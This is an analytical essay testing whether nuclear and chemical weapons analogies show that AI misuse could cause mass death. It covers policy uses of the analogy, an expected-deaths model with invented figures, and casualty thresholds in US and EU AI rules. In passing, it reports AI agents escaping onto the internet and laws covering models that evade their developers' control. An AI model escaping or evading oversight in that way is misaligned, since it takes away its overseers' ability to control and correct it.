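# Nuclear and chemical weapons as analogies for AI misuse: do they show a mass-casualty risk?

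## The comparison and the question it is meant to settle

Governments have spent decades trying to stop the spread of nuclear and chemical weapons. Many of the people who now warn about artificial intelligence (AI) compare the spread of powerful AI systems to the spread of these weapons, and some of them conclude that a person with the right system could kill on a comparable scale. If they are right, governments should treat the misuse of AI, including cyberattacks on power, water and other infrastructure, as a danger of mass death. Otherwise, a good deal of policy is based on a mistaken comparison.

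In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that analysts have likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty other things, but that nuclear weapons appear to have become the favourite comparison. Chemical weapons are named less often, and usually as part of a broader category.

### Terms

Proliferation is the spread of a weapon, or of the ability to make one, to more states or groups. Nonproliferation is policy that tries to stop this by controlling materials, equipment, knowledge or access. Its best-known institution is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. IAEA inspectors account for the nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons and check that nobody has diverted any of it to a secret weapons programme. These checks are necessary because nuclear technology is dual-use, meaning it has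 both peaceful and harmful uses. For example, fissile material can fuel a power station or a bomb.

AI is also dual-use. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA at the University of Vienna, points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of nuclear technology lay, and that states settled it by negotiation. She thinks people get this history wrong when they object, as they sometimes do, that nuclear technology has a hard line between the two uses, unlike AI.

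"Weapon of mass destruction" (WMD) is a legal and political category. Definitions differ, but its core is nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, which specialists call CBRN. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and a biological weapon spreads disease or a toxin from a living organism. Biological weapons feature prominently in warnings about AI, even when the speaker compares AI to the nuclear bomb.

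A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) follows a definition which adds that the model could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The plainer definition is better because the other assumes part of the conclusion in dispute. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are available for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and can refuse a request or cut off a user.

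Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. It doesn't include harm that the system causes on its own, for instance by breaking into a computer that nobody told it to attack. Iskander Rehman, a security strategist writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point in November 2025, observes that nuclear security means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties, whereas AI safety must also control a system that might outwit its makers. This difference is smaller for misuse, because a person decides to do the harm, as with a nuclear weapon.

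### Who makes the comparison, and for what

Leaders of AI companies mostly use the nuclear comparison to argue for an international body. According to Röhrlich, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was a precedent for regulating a technology. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that year asking the world to rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an IAEA equivalent for AI. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, has also pointed to the IAEA as a guide.

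Altman has kept returning to the idea. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him saying in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world may need "something like an IAEA". Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* reports that in the same speech he warned that someone could misuse open-source biological models to create pathogens, and called for society-wide defences against such threats. By July he was citing aviation safety rules and international financial standards alongside the IAEA, in a Financial Times opinion piece that SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, prefers rules closer to those of the US aviation regulator, but he used a nuclear comparison when discussing exports. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is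 ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports an interview in which he said that selling such chips to China is "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

Altman treats the nuclear age as a precedent for shared rules, but parts of the US government have treated it as a precedent for racing to build advanced AI first. Gibbons cites a US congressional commission on China that in 2024 recommended a programme to race for advanced AI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. She also quotes the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

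Members of Congress use the comparison to argue for penalties and bans. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence, and to pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set rules. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sanders's office, gives a maximum prison term of 20 years and describes it as similar to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The announcement mixes two dangers. Most of it concerns AI that escapes its makers' control, such as the more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that found their own way onto the internet. One sentence concerns weapons that people might make with AI. It argues that because researchers have used AI to create new viruses, somebody could use it to develop bioweapons that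 kill tens of millions. Only that sentence is about misuse, and evidence that AI can escape control does not support it. Senator Ted Cruz, quoted by Semafor, is working with colleagues from both parties on a narrower bill about catastrophic "biological or nuclear threats".

Security strategists tend to use the comparison only in part and with reservations. In February 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that Manhattan Project scientists founded in 1945, brought together more than 60 people from government, industry, academia and philanthropy. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the analogy "informative and incomplete". The participants saw similarities in the scale of investment, the dual uses and the potential for catastrophe. But they noted that states built and guarded the bomb, while private firms build most AI for commercial customers,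 and they doubted that an agency modelled on the IAEA would suit AI.

Others reject the comparison as a basis for policy. Horowitz (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for each sector. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford's centre for international security, warns that likening AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, opposes global control over AI, according to RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

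### Severity, spread and control

These people often use the same comparison to make different claims. Some claims are about severity, that someone who misuses AI could kill as many people as nuclear weapons can. The sentence about tens of millions of deaths in the Sanders announcement concerns severity. Others are about spread, that dangerous AI will reach many hands as the weapons did, or as people once feared they would. Amodei's remark about North Korea concerns spread. Still others are about control, that the measures which restrained the weapons would also restrain AI, and Altman's appeals to the IAEA concern this. Accepting one of these claims is not in itself a reason to accept the others.

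The harm nuclear weapons can do is severe, but the weapons have not spread widely. Ankit Panda, a nuclear strategist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, recalls in an essay for the February roundtable that more than 300 American bombers took part in the March 1945 raid on Tokyo, which left over 100,000 people dead. That August, one aircraft destroyed Hiroshima with one bomb. Röhrlich writes that several leading figures of the early nuclear age believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading around the world. Eight decades later, Herzog (2025) counts only nine nuclear-armed states in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*.

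The reverse can also happen. Röhrlich mentions the use of language models to manipulate voters. That ability could reach every political campaign on earth and seriously damage elections while killing hardly anyone. Evidence that a harmful capability has become easy to get and common therefore doesn't establish that it can cause mass death.

Controls can also suit AI where severity is absent. Some researchers want AI developers to report accidents and near misses, as operators of nuclear power stations and airlines do, and this could be worth doing even if AI never killed anybody. Conversely, the old controls might fail even if severity and spread both turned out to be real. Panda explains that physics lets the IAEA say roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium is a "significant quantity". No one can give an equivalent figure for computing power, because data, training methods and system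 design also affect what a model can do. SiliconANGLE adds that an inspector can walk through an enrichment plant, but outsiders see little of what happens inside the data centres where developers train frontier models.

In *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026), Panda and a co-author argue that people trying to verify limits on AI can still benefit from the long history of verifying limits on nuclear weapons. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), his podcast discussion with a colleague, adds that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. So one can accept the control claim for some methods and reject it for others.

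Severity is the easiest of the three to take for granted, and the comparison with a bomb makes it look simpler than it is. A bomb kills by exploding, whereas an AI model does harm "downstream", in Gibbons's word, after its developer has released it and somebody has used it maliciously. With a biological weapon, the model would help a person who still had to make and use the weapon. How many people die then depends on what the model adds to what that person could already do, what else the person needs, and the defences in the way. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) takes the similar view that AI changes the speed, scale and complexity of existing risks. If that is correct, much of the severity comes from the weapon, and the open question is how much AI raises the chance that someone builds and uses it.

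### What researchers have done with the analogy

Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, has made the most systematic attempt to determine what the comparison is useful for. She searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, pairing "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control", "IAEA" and "atoms for peace". She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions, and added more from their reference lists. She was left with 43 after excluding works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or proposed only that existing treaties or law cover particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons.

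These rules suited Hatz's purpose of collecting lessons, but they bias the sample by excluding any author who examines the analogy, finds it hopeless and recommends nothing. Hatz discusses such critics separately, so the number 43 counts scholars who have found a use for nuclear history and doesn't measure opinion on whether the comparison holds.

She sorts the studies into four problem areas. The first is the early development of a transformative technology, when nobody yet knows what it will do. Studies in this area cover the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and the Baruch Plan, a postwar American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. According to one account in her review, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The second area is international security and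 strategy, including proposals to adapt nuclear deterrence to rivalry over superintelligence. Most of these scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race because AI, unlike a weapon, is a general-purpose technology. One group of researchers did model it as a race, and found that spending on safety can raise the risk by encouraging rivals to deploy immature systems sooner.

Another group of studies concerns international institutions and agreements. The IAEA is the most discussed model, and verification is the recurring difficulty. Several authors propose monitoring computer chips instead of software, because chips are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. Sastry and colleagues, who made that argument in 2024, also acknowledge that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation for a detector to find, and that releasing a trained model's parameters has no direct nuclear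 parallel. The remaining studies concern safety regulation within a country and draw more on nuclear power than on nuclear weapons. Under these proposals, developers would have to show in advance that a risk stays below a set limit, and liability law would determine who pays after a disaster.

Hatz's central finding is that much of this work does not need AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. Scholars use nuclear terms such as deterrence and stability to describe where the two cases differ. They also draw warnings from nuclear history, including from policies that would fail if applied to AI. And they find it easier to propose drastic measures because statesmen once seriously discussed handing the most dangerous technology of their time to an international authority. This is a fair reply to critics who think listing the differences settles the argument.

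But it defends the analogy as a tool for thinking about policy, and none of these uses shows how likely a mass killing with AI is or how many people would die in it. A word like "deterrence" applies to large dangers and small ones. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a lesson about diplomacy whether the technology can kill a hundred people or a hundred million. Hatz also reports that authors often justify the comparison by the size of the potential harm. Those authors already assume that AI could be catastrophic, so counting their studies as evidence for it would be circular.

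The participants in the February roundtable described the catastrophic risks of using nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain and still changing. Hiroshima showed how severe a nuclear attack is, but the history of nuclear weapons cannot show how many deaths AI misuse might cause. That estimate has to come from evidence about what people can do with the models.

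## Putting the argument in a form that can be tested

### How an argument from analogy works

People who argue from analogy compare a source case they understand with a target case they want to understand. They list features that the two share, point to a further feature of the source, and infer that the target has it too. Here the source is nuclear or chemical weapons, the target is the misuse of AI, and the further feature is the power to kill a great many people in one attack.

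Many arguments with this form are worthless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "is the same colour as" has the same logical properties among swans as "is the same length as" has among lines. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of the same length to do so. The similarity is real but has nothing to do with why swans flock. Counting similarities, as many textbooks recommend, is therefore a bad way to judge an analogy.

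Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed a better test in 1966. She listed the features of the two cases in two columns and distinguished the similarities across the columns from the connections within each column. On her account, the connections in the source column must be causal, and the analogy fails if the target turns out to lack the features those connections depend on. Physicists, for instance, once treated heat conduction as if it were the flow of a fluid. Hesse thought this analogy became unacceptable when they discovered that heat isn't conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

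Her causal rule is a little too strict. It would rule out Benjamin Franklin's 1749 prediction that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin knew that points attracted the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory, and he had listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the fluid, but he knew of no causal link between those properties and the attraction. Paul Bartha's 2010 version of the test allows for such cases. It requires a clear connection in the source, causal or otherwise, between the shared features and the one to be inferred. It also requires some reason to think the same connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference between the two. For the weapons comparison, the main question is whether the shared features are the ones that produced the deaths in the source case.

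Several popular similarities between AI and nuclear weapons fail this test. Those that the Federation of American Scientists' participants saw included large budgets, dual uses and the potential for catastrophe. Large budgets and dual uses did not cause the deaths at Hiroshima, and citing the potential for catastrophe assumes what the argument is meant to prove.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | AI misuse | Did it produce the deaths in the source case? |
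|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful and harmful uses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rival states racing to lead | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts warning of catastrophe | Yes | Yes | No |
| One device can destroy a city | Yes | No, unless AI helps someone obtain such a device | Yes |

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat every difference as a refutation of the analogy. The psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a match between systems of relations, which can hold even if the things compared look nothing alike. So the fact that enriched uranium is a metal and an AI model is a file of numbers counts against the analogy only if it affects how an attack would kill people.

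Even a good analogy may establish little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that calling a claim "plausible" can mean either that it has some degree of probability or that it deserves investigation. Franklin thought his conclusion was probable, but he still ended with "Let the experiment be made." Similarly, the comparison with nuclear weapons is a reason to investigate AI misuse.

### Analogies in policy

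Yuen Foong Khong, a scholar of how policymakers use history, wrote about what he called analogical explanation. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis* describes this as using historical examples to understand a new situation, evaluate it and forecast where an action will lead. For example, someone might argue that a concession to an aggressor will bring war because the 1938 Munich agreement with Hitler did. Governments can seldom test such a forecast before they have to decide. The Strategist considers this weakness intrinsic to the method, whether the decision is about invading Iraq or where to take a date for dinner.

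Two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Ernest May, expected officials to keep using analogies and tried to help them do so more carefully. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) summarises the methods in their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*. Staff first list what is known, unclear and presumed about the present situation. When someone offers an analogy, they list its likenesses and differences, and May advised further discussion if they found fewer than three of either. They also ask "Alexander's question", which is what new evidence would change a presumption.

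For AI misuse, the death toll at Hiroshima belongs under "known". How much a model helps an untrained attacker starts out under "unclear", and that hostile groups would be willing to rely on one is presumed. May's rule of three is easy to satisfy here because the table above already has three likenesses, but none of them bears on severity. His rule is useful for slowing people down, and Hesse's test is still needed to check whether the likenesses are relevant.

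A conclusion can be true even if the analogy used to support it is bad. According to The New York Review of Books, Neustadt and May thought President Truman drew false analogies when he sent troops to Korea in 1950, but supported his initial decision. Someone who refutes the nuclear comparison removes one argument for worrying about AI misuse but still has to examine the others.

### The severity argument in premises

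The argument that AI misuse threatens mass death needs at least six premises. The note after each one describes the kind of evidence that could support it.

1. Nuclear or chemical weapons can kill very many people in one attack. (Weapons histories.)
2. Particular properties of those weapons, such as the energy of a nuclear explosion, produce the deaths. (Weapons histories.)
3. A person who misuses AI can cause an effect with the same properties, or a different effect that is as deadly. (Direct evidence about AI.)
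4. AI gives hostile people substantial uplift, meaning that they achieve much more with a model than with the tools they would otherwise use. (Direct evidence about AI.)
5. Some of the people who gain this ability will attempt a mass killing. (Partly the histories, which record what groups with the means have tried, and partly evidence about who would use AI.)
6. Enough of these attempts will get past the remaining obstacles and defences. (The histories identify obstacles, but only direct evidence can establish whether AI removes them.)

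If all six premises hold, AI misuse creates a serious risk of mass death. How serious the risk is depends on numbers the premises don't specify, including how many deaths count as "very many".

Premise 3 covers two different kinds of attack. If a model helps somebody make a chemical weapon, the severity comes from the weapon itself and needs no analogy, so the dispute is then about premises 4 to 6. A cyberattack on a power grid uses no nuclear or chemical weapon, so the first two premises don't help, and the claim that it could cause mass death has to rest on evidence about how people die when the power or water fails.

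Alexander's question can also be applied to single premises. If a well-run trial found that novices with a frontier model got no further towards a weapon than novices with a search engine, this would count against premise 4 for that model and that task, but would not affect the first two premises. A new history of the Manhattan Project could not provide such evidence against premise 4.

### A model of expected deaths

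Researchers who study terrorism already break the risk into parts. A review of more than 60 articles and reports by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point found that this literature centres on threat, vulnerability and consequence. A simple model for AI misuse can have the same shape:

expected deaths a year = N × a × s × d

N is the number of capable hostile groups, a is each group's chance of attempting an attack in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d is the number of deaths per successful attack. If each group makes at most one attempt a year and the groups act independently, the yearly chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − a × s)^N.

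The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the arithmetic. If there are 10 groups, each with a 5% chance of making an attempt in a given year, and each attempt has a 2% chance of succeeding and killing 1,000 people, the model gives 10 expected deaths a year and about a 1% yearly chance of at least one success. The 10 deaths are an average, since nobody dies in most years and 1,000 people die in about one year in 100.

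Suppose that AI raises the number of capable groups to 100 and the chance of success to 10%, and changes nothing else. Expected deaths rise to 500 a year, and the chance of any success rises to about 39%. The fiftyfold increase in expected deaths comes entirely from more groups and better odds, since a successful attack kills no more people than before. AI is responsible for 490 of the 500 expected deaths, because 10 would have occurred without it.

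Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, has applied a more detailed model of this type to nuclear terrorism. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) used one plausible set of values to calculate a 29% chance of an attack within a decade. BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation* lists his inputs, which include two plausible nuclear terrorist groups, each with a 30% yearly chance of trying to acquire a weapon or the material for one. Arms Control Wonk (2007), a blog on nuclear policy, gives the resulting annual risk as just over 3%. These figures imply that roughly one attempt in eighteen would end in an attack. Bunn conceded that the model wasn't definitive, but said it did "make explicit the assumptions about the key factors affecting the risk", so anyone who finds 3% too high can say which input they would lower and why.

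Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, argued that formulas of this kind can misdirect money meant for protecting US infrastructure. One weakness is that the factors are not independent of each other. Suppose that in the first invented example, nine of the ten groups are unskilled, each with a 1% chance of success and 100 deaths per success, while the tenth is skilled, with an 11% chance and 9,100 deaths. The averages across the groups are still 2% and 1,000, and the yearly chance of any success is still about 1%. But expected deaths rise from 10 a year to about 50, because the group most likely to succeed is also the deadliest. The risk from AI therefore depends a good deal on whether models mainly help the unskilled groups or the skilled one.

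Attacks can also be correlated. In the second example, suppose that every attempt depends on the same software flaw, which has a one-in-ten chance of being open in any year. Expected deaths stay at 500. The chance of any success falls from 39% to about 10%, but in a year when the flaw is open, there are about five successful attacks and 5,000 deaths. A model that many groups obtain on the same day could correlate their attacks in a similar way.

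The figure for deaths per success is an average, and a few extreme events may account for much of it (a heavy tail). An average of 1,000 could mean that every successful attack kills about 1,000 people, or that one in 1,000 kills a million and the rest kill nobody. If an attack succeeds about once a century, as in the first set of numbers, the one that kills a million would come about once in 100,000 years. No historical record is long enough to tell these two cases apart.

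Finally, the chances of an attempt and of its success change as people react. Defenders repair the weaknesses that attackers have exploited and can use AI to find weaknesses before attackers do, so the chance of success may fall after the first attack. Attackers, however, choose targets that defenders have neglected. A group that expects to fail may never try, so better odds could also lead to more attempts. If AI doubled both the chance of an attempt and the chance of success, expected deaths would quadruple.

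### Common errors

All four numbers in the model have to refer to the same kind of attack. People make a mistake when they take the deaths per successful attack from the nuclear bomb, perhaps 100,000, and the number of capable groups from something far easier, such as using a chatbot. The product is enormous, but it doesn't correspond to any attack that anyone could carry out.

A related error is to overestimate the chance that an attack with many steps will succeed. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises American officials for focusing on worst cases, inflating terrorists' abilities, and adding probabilities they should have multiplied. If an attack has five steps and a group has an even chance at each, it completes all five about 3% of the time. Perfect help with one step raises this to only about 6%.

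People also tend to choose the most famous case. In early 1976 a flu virus resembling that of the 1918 pandemic appeared among army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey. The memory of 1918 "loomed large", according to *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* (2006), and health officials began a mass vaccination campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg recount in *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978) that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine and the disease never reappeared. The viruses were similar, but that didn't establish that the new one would spread, and the analogy failed as a forecast. Preparing for a pandemic may still have been reasonable, because even a small chance of another 1918 justifies some expense. In the debate about AI, the famous case is the atomic bomb. Someone who began instead with chemical weapons, which many more states and groups could obtain and which have rarely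 caused mass death, might expect something quite different.

Adding a second history helps only if nobody treats either one as a general law. The political scientist Alexander George called it dangerous to draw lessons from a single case. Donato gives the example of planners who took American counterinsurgency tactics that had succeeded in Iraq to Afghanistan, when listing the differences between the two wars might have warned them. People could likewise conclude from the history of one weapon that "dangerous technologies always spread" or that "controls keep dangerous technologies rare", and either claim should be stated with the conditions under which it held.

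The last error is to treat the absence of past disasters as proof of safety. The chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 90% under the first set of invented numbers and less than 1% under the second. A quiet decade would therefore be strong evidence against the second set, but would hardly distinguish the first from no danger at all. Bunn's estimate put the chance that no terrorist group would set off a nuclear weapon in the following decade at 71%, and none did. A quiet decade is also evidence about the groups and tools of that decade, so it is a poor guide if a new model gives attackers abilities they lacked before.

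### Estimating harms that have no precedent

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate disasters that have never happened. They divide possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has yet imagined. An analyst who counts only the first kind assumes that nothing worse than the worst remembered event can occur, a mistake they call the Lucretius problem, using a term from the writer Nassim Taleb.

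As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose copying a method the US government already uses with insurers. For its terrorism insurance programme, the government has described an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive material over part of Atlanta, specifying the street corner and the wind, and asked insurers to estimate their losses. No such attack has ever happened. Under the proposal, one team would write equally specific scenarios about AI. A separate group of underwriters, who price risks for insurers, would estimate how often each scenario might happen and how much damage it would do. An agency would combine their estimates with data on real events, publish the result and commission the next scenario.

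In one of their own scenarios, an attacker uses AI to make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. They present this as a bioweapon catastrophe, although a nerve agent is a chemical weapon and doesn't spread from person to person as an infection can. In the story, 5,000 people ride in the contaminated cars, and the underwriters would have to work out how many of them die. The scenario draws on an idea from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, that the people who know how to make such weapons and the people who want to use them are almost entirely different people. AI could give the people who want to use these weapons the skills to make them. In the simple model, this would increase N.

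The paper uses mathematics similar to that model's, multiplying the frequency of events by their average severity. It also calculates how much risk an analyst misses by overlooking scenarios. If a hypothetical attack would kill 1,000 people once a century, it adds 10 expected deaths a year. An analyst with a 25% chance of thinking of it will, on average, leave out 7.5 of those deaths.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is the most useful part of the proposal. A vivid story makes its ending seem likely, and underwriters who didn't write it are freer to call that ending nearly impossible. But this only works if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues find that if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the process could lead a regulator to ban something because of an inflated estimate. They also acknowledge that writers may keep inventing disasters like the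 ones they already know, that real attacks may come in bursts after someone discovers a new method, and that malicious people could learn from the scenarios.

The paper gives no estimate for any AI scenario. Its proof that speculation improves on the historical record assumes that the underwriters' errors average to zero. An insurer who misprices hurricanes finds out within a few seasons, but Carpenter and colleagues admit that there is no such check for an attack that has never happened.

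## Choosing a threshold for mass casualties

An estimate of the risk of a mass-casualty attack depends on how many casualties count as "mass". If attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold rise in deaths, attacks that kill more than 50 people are 20 times as common as those that kill more than 1,000, and 200 times as common as those that kill more than 10,000. Two estimates could therefore differ by a factor of 200 only because they use different thresholds.

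Existing definitions also differ in what they count. Some depend on the type of weapon and require no victims, while others set a minimum number of deaths and injuries or a minimum amount of financial damage. Three hypothetical attacks show the differences. In the poison attack, a chemical release kills about a dozen people and injures thousands, much like the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. In the cyberattack, hackers do two billion dollars of damage and nobody dies. In the blackout, hackers cut off a region's electricity for weeks, and several hundred people die indirectly, for example from heat or because medical equipment in their homes stops working.

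### Definitions of weapons of mass destruction

In August 1948 the United Nations Commission for Conventional Armaments listed the weapons it considered unconventional and therefore outside its remit: atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. It also included any future weapons with "characteristics comparable in destructive effect to those of the atomic bomb" or the other listed weapons.

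The commission set no casualty figure. It counted all lethal chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, so the poison attack would qualify even if everybody survived. A cyberattack could qualify only under the clause on future weapons, which is hard to apply because it allows more than one comparison. A blackout that kills several hundred people is far less destructive than the atomic bomb but deadlier than many chemical attacks. Whether to call such an attack a weapon of mass destruction is a separate dispute that the 1948 wording doesn't settle.

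Definitions of "weapons of mass destruction" later multiplied. Enemark (2011), in *Farewell to WMD*, describes "profound uncertainty" about what the term means. He cites a 2006 survey by Seth Carus, of the US National Defense University, who found more than 40 definitions. The narrowest cover only nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Others add radiological weapons or high explosives. Some depend on the scale of death or destruction, regardless of the type of weapon, and the broadest include mass disruption, which a cyberattack could cause without hurting anyone.

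American criminal law is broad in a different way. Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code covers weapons that use toxic chemicals, biological agents or dangerous radiation, but also "any destructive device", which the code defines elsewhere to include ordinary bombs, grenades and mines. Prosecutors used this section against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of two brothers whose homemade bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. The section sets no minimum number of victims. A threat or an attempt is enough, and the target can be property alone. A death affects only the sentence, which can then be the death penalty.

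On a plain reading of this law, someone who plants a pipe bomb in an empty warehouse has used a weapon of mass destruction, while hackers who kill several hundred people by causing a blackout have not. That may be tolerable in a criminal code, since prosecutors can charge the hackers with other crimes, but it makes the statute useless for measuring severity. Even if AI could help somebody build a "weapon of mass destruction" in the American legal sense, that weapon might kill nobody.

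### Thresholds in AI laws

Legislators who write laws about frontier AI have mostly set numerical thresholds. California's SB 1047, an early attempt that the governor vetoed in 2024, never gave a number for mass casualties. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener) SJUD Analysis* describes an early text in which a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon had to cause "mass casualties" and a cyberattack on critical infrastructure had to do at least $500 million of damage. That text also required uplift, meaning that the harm had to be significantly more difficult to cause without the model. ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* summarises the version that the legislature passed, in which mass casualties became an alternative to the $500 million.

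Its successor, SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Deaths and serious injuries count together, so a poisoning with 12 deaths would need at least 39 serious injuries to qualify.

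The number 50 was a late choice. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, set the threshold at more than 100 people. New York made almost the same change. The original text of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Counsel Stack reproduces, required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, she signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The definition in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) now matches California's almost word for word.

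Both states' definitions cover two main kinds of misuse. In the first, a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. In the second, a model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The definitions also include a model that evades its developer's or user's control, which need not involve misuse.

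A cyberattack can therefore meet the definition through property damage alone, but only if the model acts largely on its own. A criminal who has a model write malicious code, then chooses the targets and directs the attack personally, may fall outside the definition however much damage follows. This gap is strange, because that person is clearly misusing AI, and a chemist who got the same amount of help with a nerve agent would be covered. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE bill as introduced covered criminal conduct by a model with "limited human intervention", which could have included more of these cases than the final wording does.

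The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would close the gap. Representatives from both parties introduced it on July 23, 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026), and it is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill's definition uses nearly the same casualty and damage figures as the state laws but also covers help with a "cyber weapon" that is not otherwise publicly available (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The definition would therefore apply even if a human directed the attack.

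The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, by contrast sets no threshold in deaths or money. The code is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess CBRN risks, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Cyber offence means enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, so an attack can count even if no one is hurt. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, but ten days to report a death.

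| | Status in December 2026 | Deaths or injuries | Money | Weapons misuse covered | Cyber misuse covered | Must a cyberattack have victims? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | $500 million or more, but not for weapons | Creation or use of CBRN weapons | Attacks on critical infrastructure, including by precise instructions | No |
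| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Attacks by a model without meaningful human oversight | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 1, 2027 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | No |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Pending in the House | 50 or more deaths or serious injuries | $1 billion or more | Help with CBRN weapons that is not publicly available | As in SB 53, plus help with a cyber weapon | No |
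| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | No number | No number | Help with CBRN attacks | Large-scale, sophisticated attacks | No |

Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes.

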